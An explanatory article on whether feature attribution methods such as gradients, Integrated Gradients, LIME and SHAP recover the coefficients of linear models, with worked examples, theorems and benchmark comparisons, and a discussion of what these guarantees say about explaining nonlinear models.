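# Do guarantees about recovering the coefficients of linear models hold for explanations of nonlinear models?

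## What does it mean to recover a model's coefficients?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing one case and returns a prediction. The numbers, called features, might be a loan applicant's income and debts, with the probability of default as the prediction. For a photograph, they might be the brightness of each pixel, with a score for the label "gazelle" as the prediction. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. A deep network can have many millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why one applicant scored badly. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a trained model and one of its predictions and return a short account of how the model produced that prediction.

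An explanation of a prediction is most often a feature attribution, which gives each feature one number for its part in the prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame among the features, and they note that dozens of methods for computing such vectors have appeared in about a decade. The methods often give different attributions for the same prediction, and for a deep network there is usually no known correct answer, or ground truth, to check them against. Linear models do have a known correct answer, and many methods come with a proof or a test that they find it.

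### Coefficients and contributions

The output of a linear model is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. Take

f(x) = 3x1 − 2x2,

where the constant happens to be zero. The weights 3 and −2 are the coefficients. Raise x1 by one unit and the output rises by 3, whatever value x1 had before and whatever x2 is. Because of this the coefficients describe the model around any single input and also describe it everywhere, a double service that *From interpretability to inference* (2019) picks out as the special feature of linear models.

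A coefficient alone does not explain a particular prediction, because an input's contribution also depends on its value. At x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the output is 4. Here x1 has a coefficient of 3 but contributes 3 × 2 = 6. For x2, the coefficient and the contribution are both −2, but only because x2 equals 1.

A feature's contribution also depends on what the input is compared with, which often goes unstated. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that coefficient times value compares the input with an alternative in which the feature is zero, and zero can be arbitrary. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. Being male contributes nothing to the prediction if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions for everybody. The usual remedy is to name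 the reference input. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give what they call the canonical attribution for a linear model, which is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. With a reference of x1 = 1.5, the contribution of x1 to f falls from 6 to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Anyone who knows the reference can divide the contribution by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value to recover the coefficient, 3. So a method that returns contributions can still count as recovering coefficients, up to a known rescaling. The division fails only when the feature equals its reference value, because the contribution is then zero whatever the coefficient.

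### Whose coefficients?

In this literature, "true coefficients" can mean at least three things: the coefficients of the process that generated the data, those of a model fitted to the data, or those of a surrogate model, which is a simple imitation of the fitted model. Suppose a process produces outcomes equal to 3x1 − 2x2 plus random noise. An analyst collects a few hundred cases and fits a linear model, 2.8x1 − 1.8x2. A colleague who cannot see inside that model runs it on altered inputs near one case, fits a surrogate to the outputs, and gets coefficients of 1.4 and −0.9. These are half the fitted model's coefficients, possibly because the surrogate's inputs are on a different scale.

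Classical statistics deals with the coefficients of the process. Its guarantees specify how much data, or how little noise, an estimator needs to get close to 3 and −2. *The broken-sample problem revisited II* (2026) proves a guarantee for cases where the analyst has the inputs and the outcomes but doesn't know which outcome belongs to which input, as can happen in flow cytometry. The theorem, which doesn't involve any explanation method, shows that with d features, recovery is possible when the noise variance is below the order of 1/(d log d), and that no estimator is useful above it.

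The guarantees for explanation methods mostly concern the fitted model. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) treats the model as a given function and assumes nothing about how it was learned. It shows that if the function is linear, the average coefficients returned by the method LIME are proportional to the function's partial derivatives. In the story above, a method with such a guarantee should recover 2.8 and −1.8. An answer of 3 and −2 would be an error, even though it is closer to the real-world relationship.

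Theorems about the surrogate's own coefficients are easy to mistake for recovery results. A surrogate is fitted to a random sample of altered inputs, so its coefficients vary slightly between runs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) bounds the number of samples a variant of LIME needs to come within a chosen distance of the answer it would give with unlimited samples. The bound applies to any function with outputs between −1 and 1, linear or not. It shows that the method settles on an answer, but not whether that answer is a good one. The paper separately proves a recovery result, that on a linear model the explanations are proportional to the model's weights.

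Which meaning matters depends on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, worked through two cases with simple models and two versions of Shapley values (a rule for sharing out credit, described below). One version ignores correlations between features, so that only features the model uses get credit. The other respects the correlations and spreads credit to features that merely travel with the important ones. In the first case a model predicts loan defaults, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. When hypothetical applicants moved their top-ranked features to the average, the version that ignores correlations lowered their predicted risk far more. In the second case the team simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and wanted the 40 genes back. There the version that respects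 correlations found more of them. A bank's customer needs the model's coefficients and a biologist needs the process's. (Even the process's coefficients can mislead, since a feature unrelated to the outcome may carry a large one if it cancels noise in another feature.)

Benchmarks do not always distinguish the rule that generated the labels from the model trained on them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates labels from a linear rule with randomly drawn weights, trains a network with four hidden layers on them, and scores explanations of the network against a formula built from the rule's weights. The network classified 92.1% of test cases correctly, but a network can reach that accuracy without having learned those weights. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that it is faithful to a network that works differently from the rule.

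An explanation is usually called "faithful" if it matches what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge might read one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe it shows how the model made the prediction. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. Linear models are an exception because their coefficients describe them completely, apart from the constant. Checking whether a method recovers those coefficients therefore tests its faithfulness against a known correct answer.

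### Five explanation methods

Five methods account for most of the theory.

A gradient explanation lists the model's partial derivatives at one input, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at it from the linear case. They began with an image classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. They acknowledged that this reasoning does not apply directly to a deep network, so they replaced the network near the given image with its best linear approximation, whose weights are the derivatives.

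A model's gradients can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. To address this, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy, and averages the results. In the paper's experiments, the resulting pictures changed little beyond about 50 copies.

Integrated Gradients can credit a feature even where the model's output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients "a natural analog of the model coefficients" but give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, as if the feature had no effect. Their method picks a reference input, such as a black image. For each feature, it averages the gradient along the straight line from the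 reference to the actual input and multiplies that average by the change in that feature. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the reference.

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's prediction without using the model's internals. It makes altered copies of the input, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear surrogate with few non-zero coefficients to those predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME makes the copies by greying out patches, so the surrogate's inputs are on/off indicators for patches, not pixel values.

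*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. If a firm's profit depends on which employees turn up, an employee's Shapley value is the extra profit from adding that person to the colleagues already there, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. SHAP replaces the employees with features and the profit with the model's expected output when only some of the feature values are known.

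These methods return different kinds of numbers. Gradients and SmoothGrad give slopes, which are directly comparable to coefficients, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP give contributions. LIME gives the coefficients of its surrogate. When the surrogate's inputs are on/off switches, these coefficients behave more like contributions, since each measures the change in the surrogate's output when an input goes from absent to present.

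*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explanation methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and a common form of SHAP, each amount to fitting a linear function to the model around the input. They differ in where they sample the model and how they measure the error of the fit. The paper proposes a standard called model recovery, under which the explanation should equal the model if the model is as simple as the functions used to explain it. For linear explanations, this means returning the coefficients of a linear model, which is reasonable to expect of methods that fit linear functions.

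### Adding an interaction

Now add one term to the example:

h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2.

The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. As Butler and colleagues stress, this is a property of the model and does not depend on whether the two features are correlated in the data. Collecting the terms that contain x1 gives (3 + 4x2)x1, so a one-unit rise in x1 now changes the output by 3 + 4x2.

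| Value of x2 | Effect on f of raising x1 by one | Effect on h of raising x1 by one |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |

The effect on h even changes sign. The 3 in front of x1 in the formula for h is the effect of x1 only when x2 is zero, so it changes with the choice of zero. If we measure the second feature from a starting point one unit higher, so that z = x2 − 1, the same function becomes 7x1 − 2z + 4x1z − 2. The coefficient of x1 is now 7, although the model's behaviour has not changed. The same shift turns f into 3x1 − 2z − 2, where the coefficient of x1 is still 3. That coefficient is therefore a property of f itself, whereas for h it depends on how the function is written.

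The features' contributions to the output are not well defined either. At x1 = 2, x2 = 1 the output of h is 12, with 6 from the first term, −2 from the second and 8 from the product. The 8 depends on both features, and h does not determine how to divide it between them, so an explanation method needs its own rule. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that on a linear model a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's coefficient, value and average, but on a decision tree that has learned a product of two features, it also contains a term that varies with the other feature.

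The problem comes from the interaction, not from curvature alone. The function 3x1 − 2x2² is nonlinear but additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one feature each. The effect of x1 is 3 at every input, so a method could sensibly aim to return 3. The effect of x2 varies, but only with x2.

Interactions are not rare in practice. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) splits predictions into standalone and interaction effects for six datasets and six types of model, and finds that interactions make up between 42% and 79% of the explained effect. These figures are rough because they come from only ten test cases for each pairing of dataset and model, and depend on the paper's own method of splitting the effects. On four datasets, the paper also compared pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, and in 45–57% of the pairs it classified the two features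 as acting in different ways. An attribution can therefore include the effect of an interaction without showing that there was one.

Defenders of linear explanations can reply that h is nearly linear close enough to a single input. Around x2 = 1, for example, the effect of x1 is close to 7, which is useful to know there. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME on this idea, but warned that a model may be so nonlinear even near the input that no faithful linear explanation exists. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that a model can have useful explanations of this kind at every input only if it is already simple. A proof that a method returns 3 and −2 on f is sound for f, but it is disputed whether the proof gives any reason to trust the same method on h, or on a deep network with thousands of features and no coefficients to recover, and if so, for which models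 and how far from the input.

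## What has been proved about explanations of linear models?

We can derive an explanation of a linear model, such as f(x) = 3x1 − 2x2, by substituting the model into the explanation method's definition. This takes a line or two of algebra for gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The derivation for LIME requires a long theorem, and the result is harder to interpret.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

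A linear model has the form w1x1 + … + wdxd + b. Its partial derivative with respect to xi is wi at every input, so a gradient explanation returns the coefficients exactly. The gradients that SmoothGrad averages are therefore all the same, so it also returns the coefficients, however much noise it adds. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and returns wixi.

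Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from the reference to the input and multiplies this average by the change in the feature. The average is again wi, so the result is wi(xi − ri), where ri is the feature's reference value.

SHAP reveals the feature values one at a time and averages the resulting changes in the model's expected output over all possible orders. In a linear model with independent features, revealing xi replaces its mean with its actual value, so the expected output changes by wi(xi − mean of xi). This change is the same in every order, so it is also the average. Lundberg and Lee state this result as a corollary. They give the constant added to the attributions as b, but the attributions add up to the prediction only if that constant is the model's average output. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves the same formula for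 linear models with several outputs and independent, normally distributed features.

The table applies these formulas to f at the input (2, 1), for data whose average is (1, 1).

| Method | Formula | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | wi | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | wixi | 6 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | wixi | 6 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (1, 1) | wi(xi − 1) | 3 | 0 |
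| SHAP | wi(xi − mean) | 3 | 0 |

All five rows are correct. The pair 6 and −2 adds up to the output, 4. The pair 3 and 0 adds up to 3, which is 4 minus 1, the output at the average input. SHAP assigns 0 to x2 because x2 is at its average, so only an explanation of an input with a different x2 would reveal the coefficient −2.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things, not because some explain better than others. They trained a neural network on simulated data in which one feature, with an average of 2, adds its own value to the outcome. The gradient for that feature was close to 1 in every case. Gradient times input should average 2 if the network fits well. Measuring contributions from the average input shifts them down.

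SHAP's formula depends on the features being independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives a replacement for correlated features, in which each unknown feature is set to its expected value given the known features. Suppose both features of f are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Learning that x1 is 2 now raises the expected value of x2 from 1 to 1.5. If x1 comes first, the expected output rises from 1 to 3, and learning x2 then raises it to 4. If x2 comes first, the expected output stays at 1, and x1 then adds 3. Averaging the two orders gives x1 a SHAP value of 2.5 and x2 a value of 0.5. So x2 gets positive credit even though it is at its average and its coefficient is negative. Rescaling 0.5 by x2's distance from its average can't recover the coefficient of −2, because that distance is zero. The version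 of SHAP that ignores correlations still returns 3 and 0.

### Axioms that force the formula, and a way around them

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have the same form on a linear model because they satisfy three popular axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that these axioms allow only one attribution for such a model. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the reference. Sensitivity requires a feature that never affects the output to get zero. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to be the sum of their attributions. Here f is the sum of 3x1 and −2x2. In the first piece, x2 has no effect, so sensitivity gives it zero and completeness assigns the whole difference, 3(x1 − r1), to x1. By the same argument, the second piece gives zero to x1 and −2(x2 −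 r2) to x2. Linearity then requires each feature's attribution for f to be the sum of its attributions for the two pieces.

A method that satisfies all three axioms must therefore return contributions, which equal the coefficients only at inputs exactly one unit from the reference. The plain gradient can return the coefficients at other inputs because it violates completeness.

For smooth nonlinear models, the axioms imply that the explanation equals the gradient times the input's distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the method satisfies a continuity condition, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model, and L is a constant that depends on the method and the input. For a linear model, M = 0, so the remainder is zero. With thousands of features and a sharply curved model, the bound can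 be too large to be useful.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the axioms too restrictive and propose dropping completeness and sensitivity. An attribution that satisfies linearity and a continuity condition must be a weighted sum (strictly, an integral) of the model's outputs across the input space. Choosing a method then means choosing the weights, and they give a choice that recovers the coefficients. With these weights, the attribution for x1 is twice the average output as x1 runs from 0 to 1 with every other feature held at 0. For f, the average is 1.5, so the attribution is 3, the coefficient of x1. Another choice of weights gives wixi.

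These results are correct, but they show how little a method may need to do to recover coefficients. The weights were picked to give the known answer for a model without a constant. If the model has a constant b, the recipe for coefficients returns wi + 2b. Applied to h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2, it returns 3 and −2, exactly as for f, because one of the two features is zero at every input it evaluates, which makes the interaction term zero. A method can therefore recover the coefficients of these linear models perfectly and be unable to distinguish f from h.

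### LIME on tabular data

LIME is harder to analyse because its surrogate is not fitted to the feature values themselves. *Explaining the Explainer*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, analyses the version for tabular data. LIME first divides the range of each feature into bins that hold equal shares of the training data, four by default. To make an altered input, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a normal distribution restricted to that bin. It then replaces each value with a 1 if it falls in the same bin as the input being explained, and with a 0 otherwise. Each altered input gets a weight of exp(−distance²/2ν²), where distance is measured from the original input and ν is a setting called the bandwidth. A small bandwidth gives almost no weight to all but the closest altered inputs. Finally, LIME uses these weights to regress the model's outputs on the ones and zeros,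 and reports the coefficients.

The theorem assumes a linear model with coefficients aj, and training data that are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally spread in every feature. It also leaves out the penalty that LIME normally adds to keep coefficients small. As the number of samples n grows, LIME's coefficients approach

βj = −ajθj / (αj(1 − αj)),

with an error of order 1/√n. Here αj is the weighted share of samples that fall in the input's bin for feature j, and θj compares the density of the weighted samples at the two edges of that bin. The formula has a simpler reading. The factor multiplying aj is the weighted average of feature j inside the bin minus its weighted average outside:

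βj = aj × (average of xj inside the bin − average of xj outside it).

We would expect this from a regression on switches, which compares the samples with a switch on to those with it off. The effects of the other features cancel because LIME draws them independently.

LIME's coefficient for each feature is therefore proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature. Doubling aj doubles βj, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But the multiplier depends on which bin the feature's value falls in, so it differs between features.

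This example uses f at (2, 1) again, with data centred on (1, 1), a standard deviation of 1 and a bandwidth of 1. The value x1 = 2 falls in the top bin. The weighted average of x1 is 2.18 for samples inside that bin and 1.04 for samples outside it, a difference of 1.14, so LIME returns 3 × 1.14 ≈ 3.41. The value x2 = 1 lies exactly on the edge between the two middle bins, and LIME assigns it to the upper one. The difference for x2 is only 0.47, so LIME returns −0.93. LIME's coefficients therefore differ in size by a factor of almost 3.7, compared with 1.5 for the true coefficients.

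If x2 is slightly below 1, it falls into the lower bin. The difference becomes −0.47 and LIME's coefficient becomes +0.93, although neither the model nor its output has changed noticeably. This value makes sense as a contribution, since a lower-than-usual x2 raises the output of f, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of the coefficient −2.

Garreau and von Luxburg checked their formula on f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight other features that don't affect the output. They ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 samples each and a bandwidth of 1. The coefficients clustered around the predicted values, about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. LIME identified the right two features, but its coefficients suggest that the first matters nearly three times as much as the second, when their true weights are equal in size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying heavily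 on the sizes of the coefficients.

They then changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature's coefficient became zero. The first feature still had a non-zero one, so the bandwidth was not too small for LIME to work at all.

The formula explains why. Weighting the samples by closeness pulls their centre from the data's mean towards the input, and pulls it further when the bandwidth is smaller. At some bandwidth, the centre may land exactly on the midpoint of the input's bin. The samples inside the bin then have the same average as those outside, and the coefficient is zero whatever aj is. If μj is the mean of the feature, σ its standard deviation, ξj its value in the input and mj the midpoint of the bin, the critical bandwidth satisfies

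ν² = σ²(ξj − mj) / (mj − μj).

A solution exists only when the midpoint lies between the mean and the input. In the example with f, no bandwidth removes x2 at x2 = 1, but a bandwidth of about 0.69 does at x2 = 1.5. The coefficient changes sign at the critical value. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

The surrogate's predictions are also inaccurate. For the input being explained, all the switches are on, and the surrogate predicts the model's output at the average of the samples in those bins rather than at the input itself. For f, that average is (2.18, 1.31), where the output is about 3.91 instead of 4. More samples do not close this small gap, and the theorem shows that the gap is non-zero in general. A surrogate made of on/off switches cannot equal a sloping line, so this version of LIME lacks model recovery, which Han and colleagues proposed as a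 standard.

Some of these faults are specific to the version of LIME that the theorem covers. The default software instead measures distance by counting how many features have left their original bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extends the analysis to this default and to arbitrary bins. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are still proportional to the model's, and unused features still get zero, up to sampling noise. An explanation depends only on which bins the input's features fall into, so it stays the same until a feature crosses a bin edge, and can then change completely.

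They also show that coefficients can cancel at certain bandwidths, but this does not happen for a linear model under the default weights. Every sample outside a feature's bin gets the same discount for that feature, so the discount does not change the average over those samples, and the formula does not depend on the bandwidth. The coefficient therefore disappears at 0.53 because the samples are weighted by ordinary distance. The multipliers are unequal under either weighting.

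### LIME on text and images

For text, LIME deletes words at random and fits a surrogate to the presence or absence of each word. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, consider a model that is linear in the words' TF-IDF scores. A word's TF-IDF score is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the wider collection, and the scores are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. They find that LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

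1.36 × the model's weight for the word × the word's score.

LIME thus returns contributions, as gradient times input does, but multiplied by 1.36. This factor comes from the scaling, which raises the scores of the remaining words when others are deleted. A word therefore has a larger effect in LIME's shortened documents than in the original. Since the factor is the same for every word, the words keep their ranking, unlike in the tabular version.

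The derivation assumes an unlimited bandwidth and a document in which no single word dominates, and it ignores errors that shrink as the number of distinct words grows. The formula seems to hold more widely. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a document of 29 distinct words, and the coefficients closely matched the formula. Their proof that LIME settles on a stable answer is much weaker than this experiment suggests, because the number of samples it requires contains the factor exp(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth of ν = 0.25, that factor is about 10^69, while LIME uses 5,000 samples by default.

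The result for images is exact and does not depend on the bandwidth. Here LIME replaces each patch of the image with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that for a model linear in the pixels, the coefficient of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of

weight × (pixel value − replacement value).

This equals the sum of the Integrated Gradients values over the patch, with the replacement image as the reference. Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formula on a handwritten digit, using black as the replacement colour and a model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. One patch near that corner was entirely black, and LIME gave it a coefficient of zero, as the formula predicted, even though the weights there were large.

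By default, LIME replaces each pixel in a patch with the patch's average colour rather than with black. Suppose the model gives every pixel in a patch the same weight, so that it responds to the patch's total brightness. The replacement leaves that total unchanged, so the model's output doesn't change and LIME returns zero for the patch, however large the weight. Whatever the replacement, LIME cannot recover the weights of single pixels, because it returns only one number per patch.

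### Tests on logistic regression and naive Bayes

These theorems describe idealised versions of the methods. In practice, software approximates SHAP from samples, and it often explains classifiers, which output a probability. The simplest such classifier, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. The weighted sum is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so the model is linear in its log odds but not in its probability, and the formula for SHAP applies only to the log odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that the average probabilities needed to compute a Shapley value have no closed-form expression, even with two independent, normally distributed features.

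*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in the output. The paper tested them on the log odds of logistic regression, taking each feature's weight times its value as the correct answer. It also tested them on naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. The log odds of naive Bayes are a sum of curved functions, one per feature, so the model is additive but not linear.

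The experiments used 20 tabular datasets and the official LIME and SHAP packages, with 5,000 samples per explanation for those two methods. The score was the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and those of the correct contributions, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
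| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

These averages are far from 1, and the scores varied between datasets. For logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.90 on a dataset of banknotes and −0.30 on one about insurance, while LIME ranged from 0.05 to 0.81. Scores also varied widely between cases in the same dataset.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the software fails on models for which theorems say it should succeed. Part of the shortfall, however, comes from the choice of correct answer. Weight times value measures a contribution from zero, whereas SHAP measures it from the average, and LIME from the samples outside the bin. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend their answer as the only decomposition that the model itself uses to compute the log odds. But rescaling the data moves the zero, and with it the supposedly correct answer. They standardised the numerical features, which puts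 their averages at zero, and left the categorical ones coded as zeros and ones. When they tried other ways of scaling the data, the models' accuracy hardly changed, but the scores on logistic regression did:

| Scaling of the data | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Minimum–maximum | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Robust | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The reference cannot fully explain the results, because SHAP and LPI should have tied. If the log odds are linear, replacing xi with its values from other cases, as LPI does, changes them on average by wi(mean of xi − xi). That is the SHAP value with its sign reversed, and the scores ignore signs. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found LPI's lead surprising and had no good explanation for it. The gap must come from how the software was run, for instance from sampling error or the data it averaged over. The closed form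 for SHAP therefore does not reliably predict the output of a package that approximates it.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a larger benchmark that also includes logistic regression. It covers LIME, SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, with 16 trained models, some of them neural networks. For logistic regression, it treats the coefficients as the correct explanation. It measures agreement by checking whether an explanation has the same top features as the coefficients, and whether it gives them the same order and signs.

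OpenXAI also includes synthetic data with a known labelling rule. A model can be accurate without following such a rule, so Agarwal and colleagues generate well-separated clusters of cases with independent features. Each cluster has its own set of relevant features and weights. They prove that any accurate model trained on these data must follow the rule.

If the coefficients are the standard, gradients and SmoothGrad always rank the features of a logistic regression correctly, because the derivative of the probability is the coefficient times a factor that all the features share. Gradient times input does not always do so. At the input (1, 4), the contributions of the two features of f are 3 and −8, so gradient times input ranks x2 first, while the coefficients 3 and −2 rank x1 first. That ranking is wrong by OpenXAI's standard but correct by the standard of Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues.

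## Why test an explanation method on linear models at all?

Anyone who can see inside a linear model can read off its coefficients, so explanation methods seem least useful on the very models where their guarantees hold. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk by von Luxburg, has this complaint as its title. Testing a method on linear models is worthwhile only if the result tells us something about the method on other models. The usual argument that it does has three premises:

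1. Linear models are among the models that the method is supposed to explain.
2. A method that is reliable for a class of models gives correct explanations of the simplest models in the class.
3. We know the correct explanation of a linear model.

If a method claims to explain a class of models that includes linear ones, but explains the linear ones incorrectly, it is unreliable for the whole class. The class of neural networks includes linear models, since a network whose units only add up weighted inputs is linear. A method that explains linear models correctly may still fail on nonlinear ones, so the test can only rule methods out.

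### The signal and the distractor

The second premise comes from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans and colleagues, 2017), which argues that "explanation methods for neural nets should work reliably in the limit of simplicity", meaning on linear models. The paper applies this standard to three methods designed for deep networks. DeconvNet and Guided BackProp work backwards from the output, like a gradient calculation, but follow different rules at ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each added to the weighted sum, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the features.

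The paper's example has two features. Let y be the quantity to predict and ε be noise that is independent of y. The features are

x1 = y + ε and x2 = ε.

If x1 = y + ε and x2 = ε, where ε is noise, the model x1 − x2 predicts y perfectly, with coefficients 1 and −1. Kindermans and colleagues call the part of the input that varies with y the signal, and the rest the distractor. If y = 1 and ε = 5, the input (6, 5) is the sum of the signal (1, 0) and the distractor (5, 5). In their view, a correct explanation should pick out the signal, which is present only in x1.

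| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeconvNet, Guided BackProp | 1 | −1 |
| LRP | 6 | −5 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 |

A linear model has no ReLU units, so DeconvNet and Guided BackProp reduce to the gradient and return the coefficients. On its own, x2 carries no information about y. Its coefficient of −1 serves to remove the noise and doesn't mean that a high x2 is evidence of a low y. If the noise in x2 were twice as strong, the coefficients would have to be 1 and −0.5, although the signal would be unchanged. LRP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, so its explanation includes the noise. With ε = 10, it would return 11 and −10 for the same prediction.

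As a remedy, Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both estimate the signal from data by dividing each feature's covariance with the model's output by the variance of that output. In the example, the resulting vector, called a pattern, is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. For a deep network, both methods estimate a pattern for every unit from its inputs and outputs. PatternNet then works backwards through the network using patterns in place of weights, while PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by the matching entry of the pattern. Because a ReLU unit treats positive and negative sums differently, a refined version estimates a separate pattern for each case.

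The example casts doubt on the third premise. If the correct explanation is the coefficients, then DeconvNet and Guided BackProp are exactly right, LRP is right up to a known rescaling, and PatternNet is wrong, because it returns (1, 0) for a model with coefficients (1, −1). Kindermans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they ask which part of the data carries information about y, rather than what the model computes. Even if we know everything about a linear model, we can disagree about its correct explanation unless we first agree on which question the explanation should answer.

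### Model recovery as a rule for choosing methods

Han and colleagues ask what the model computes. They propose model recovery both as a "sanity check" and as a guiding principle for choosing between methods. A method passes if some setting of its perturbation distribution makes its surrogate equal to the model at every input, whenever the model is as simple as the surrogate. Which methods pass depends on the type of input:

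| Methods | Continuous inputs | Inputs of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Pass | Not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Fail | Not applicable |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Fail | Pass |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise to the input, and KernelSHAP is a common way of computing SHAP. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how much the output falls.

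The five methods that fail on continuous inputs return wᵢxᵢ instead of the wᵢ that the test requires. Han and colleagues show that a small change would let them pass on a linear model. These methods give the model the perturbed input but give the surrogate only the perturbation, such as a set of on/off switches. If both receive the perturbed input, the surrogate recovers the coefficients. For Integrated Gradients, this amounts to leaving out the final multiplication by the input, and gradient times input becomes the gradient.

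Returning wixi is probably not a fault, because it correctly answers a different question from the one the coefficients answer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where both answers are useful. A linear model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The coefficients show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions wixi are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital will come from the first.

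When the inputs are 0 or 1, a feature's contribution equals its coefficient if the feature is 1, so the switch-based methods recover the coefficient. If the feature is 0, turning it off changes nothing, so these methods cannot find its coefficient. For discrete inputs with more values, such as a number of children, Han and colleagues recommend none of the eight methods. Their reason involves nonlinear models such as sin(πx), which is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. A method that only switches x between those values cannot distinguish this function from one that is zero everywhere.

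Their experiments on linear regression agreed with the algebra. The model predicted life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health features of countries, and the team explained its predictions for 100 test cases. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input returned the weights times the inputs. The methods fell into the same two groups on a neural network with three hidden layers trained on the same data, with similar explanations within each group. The linear result therefore predicted which methods would give similar explanations of the network.

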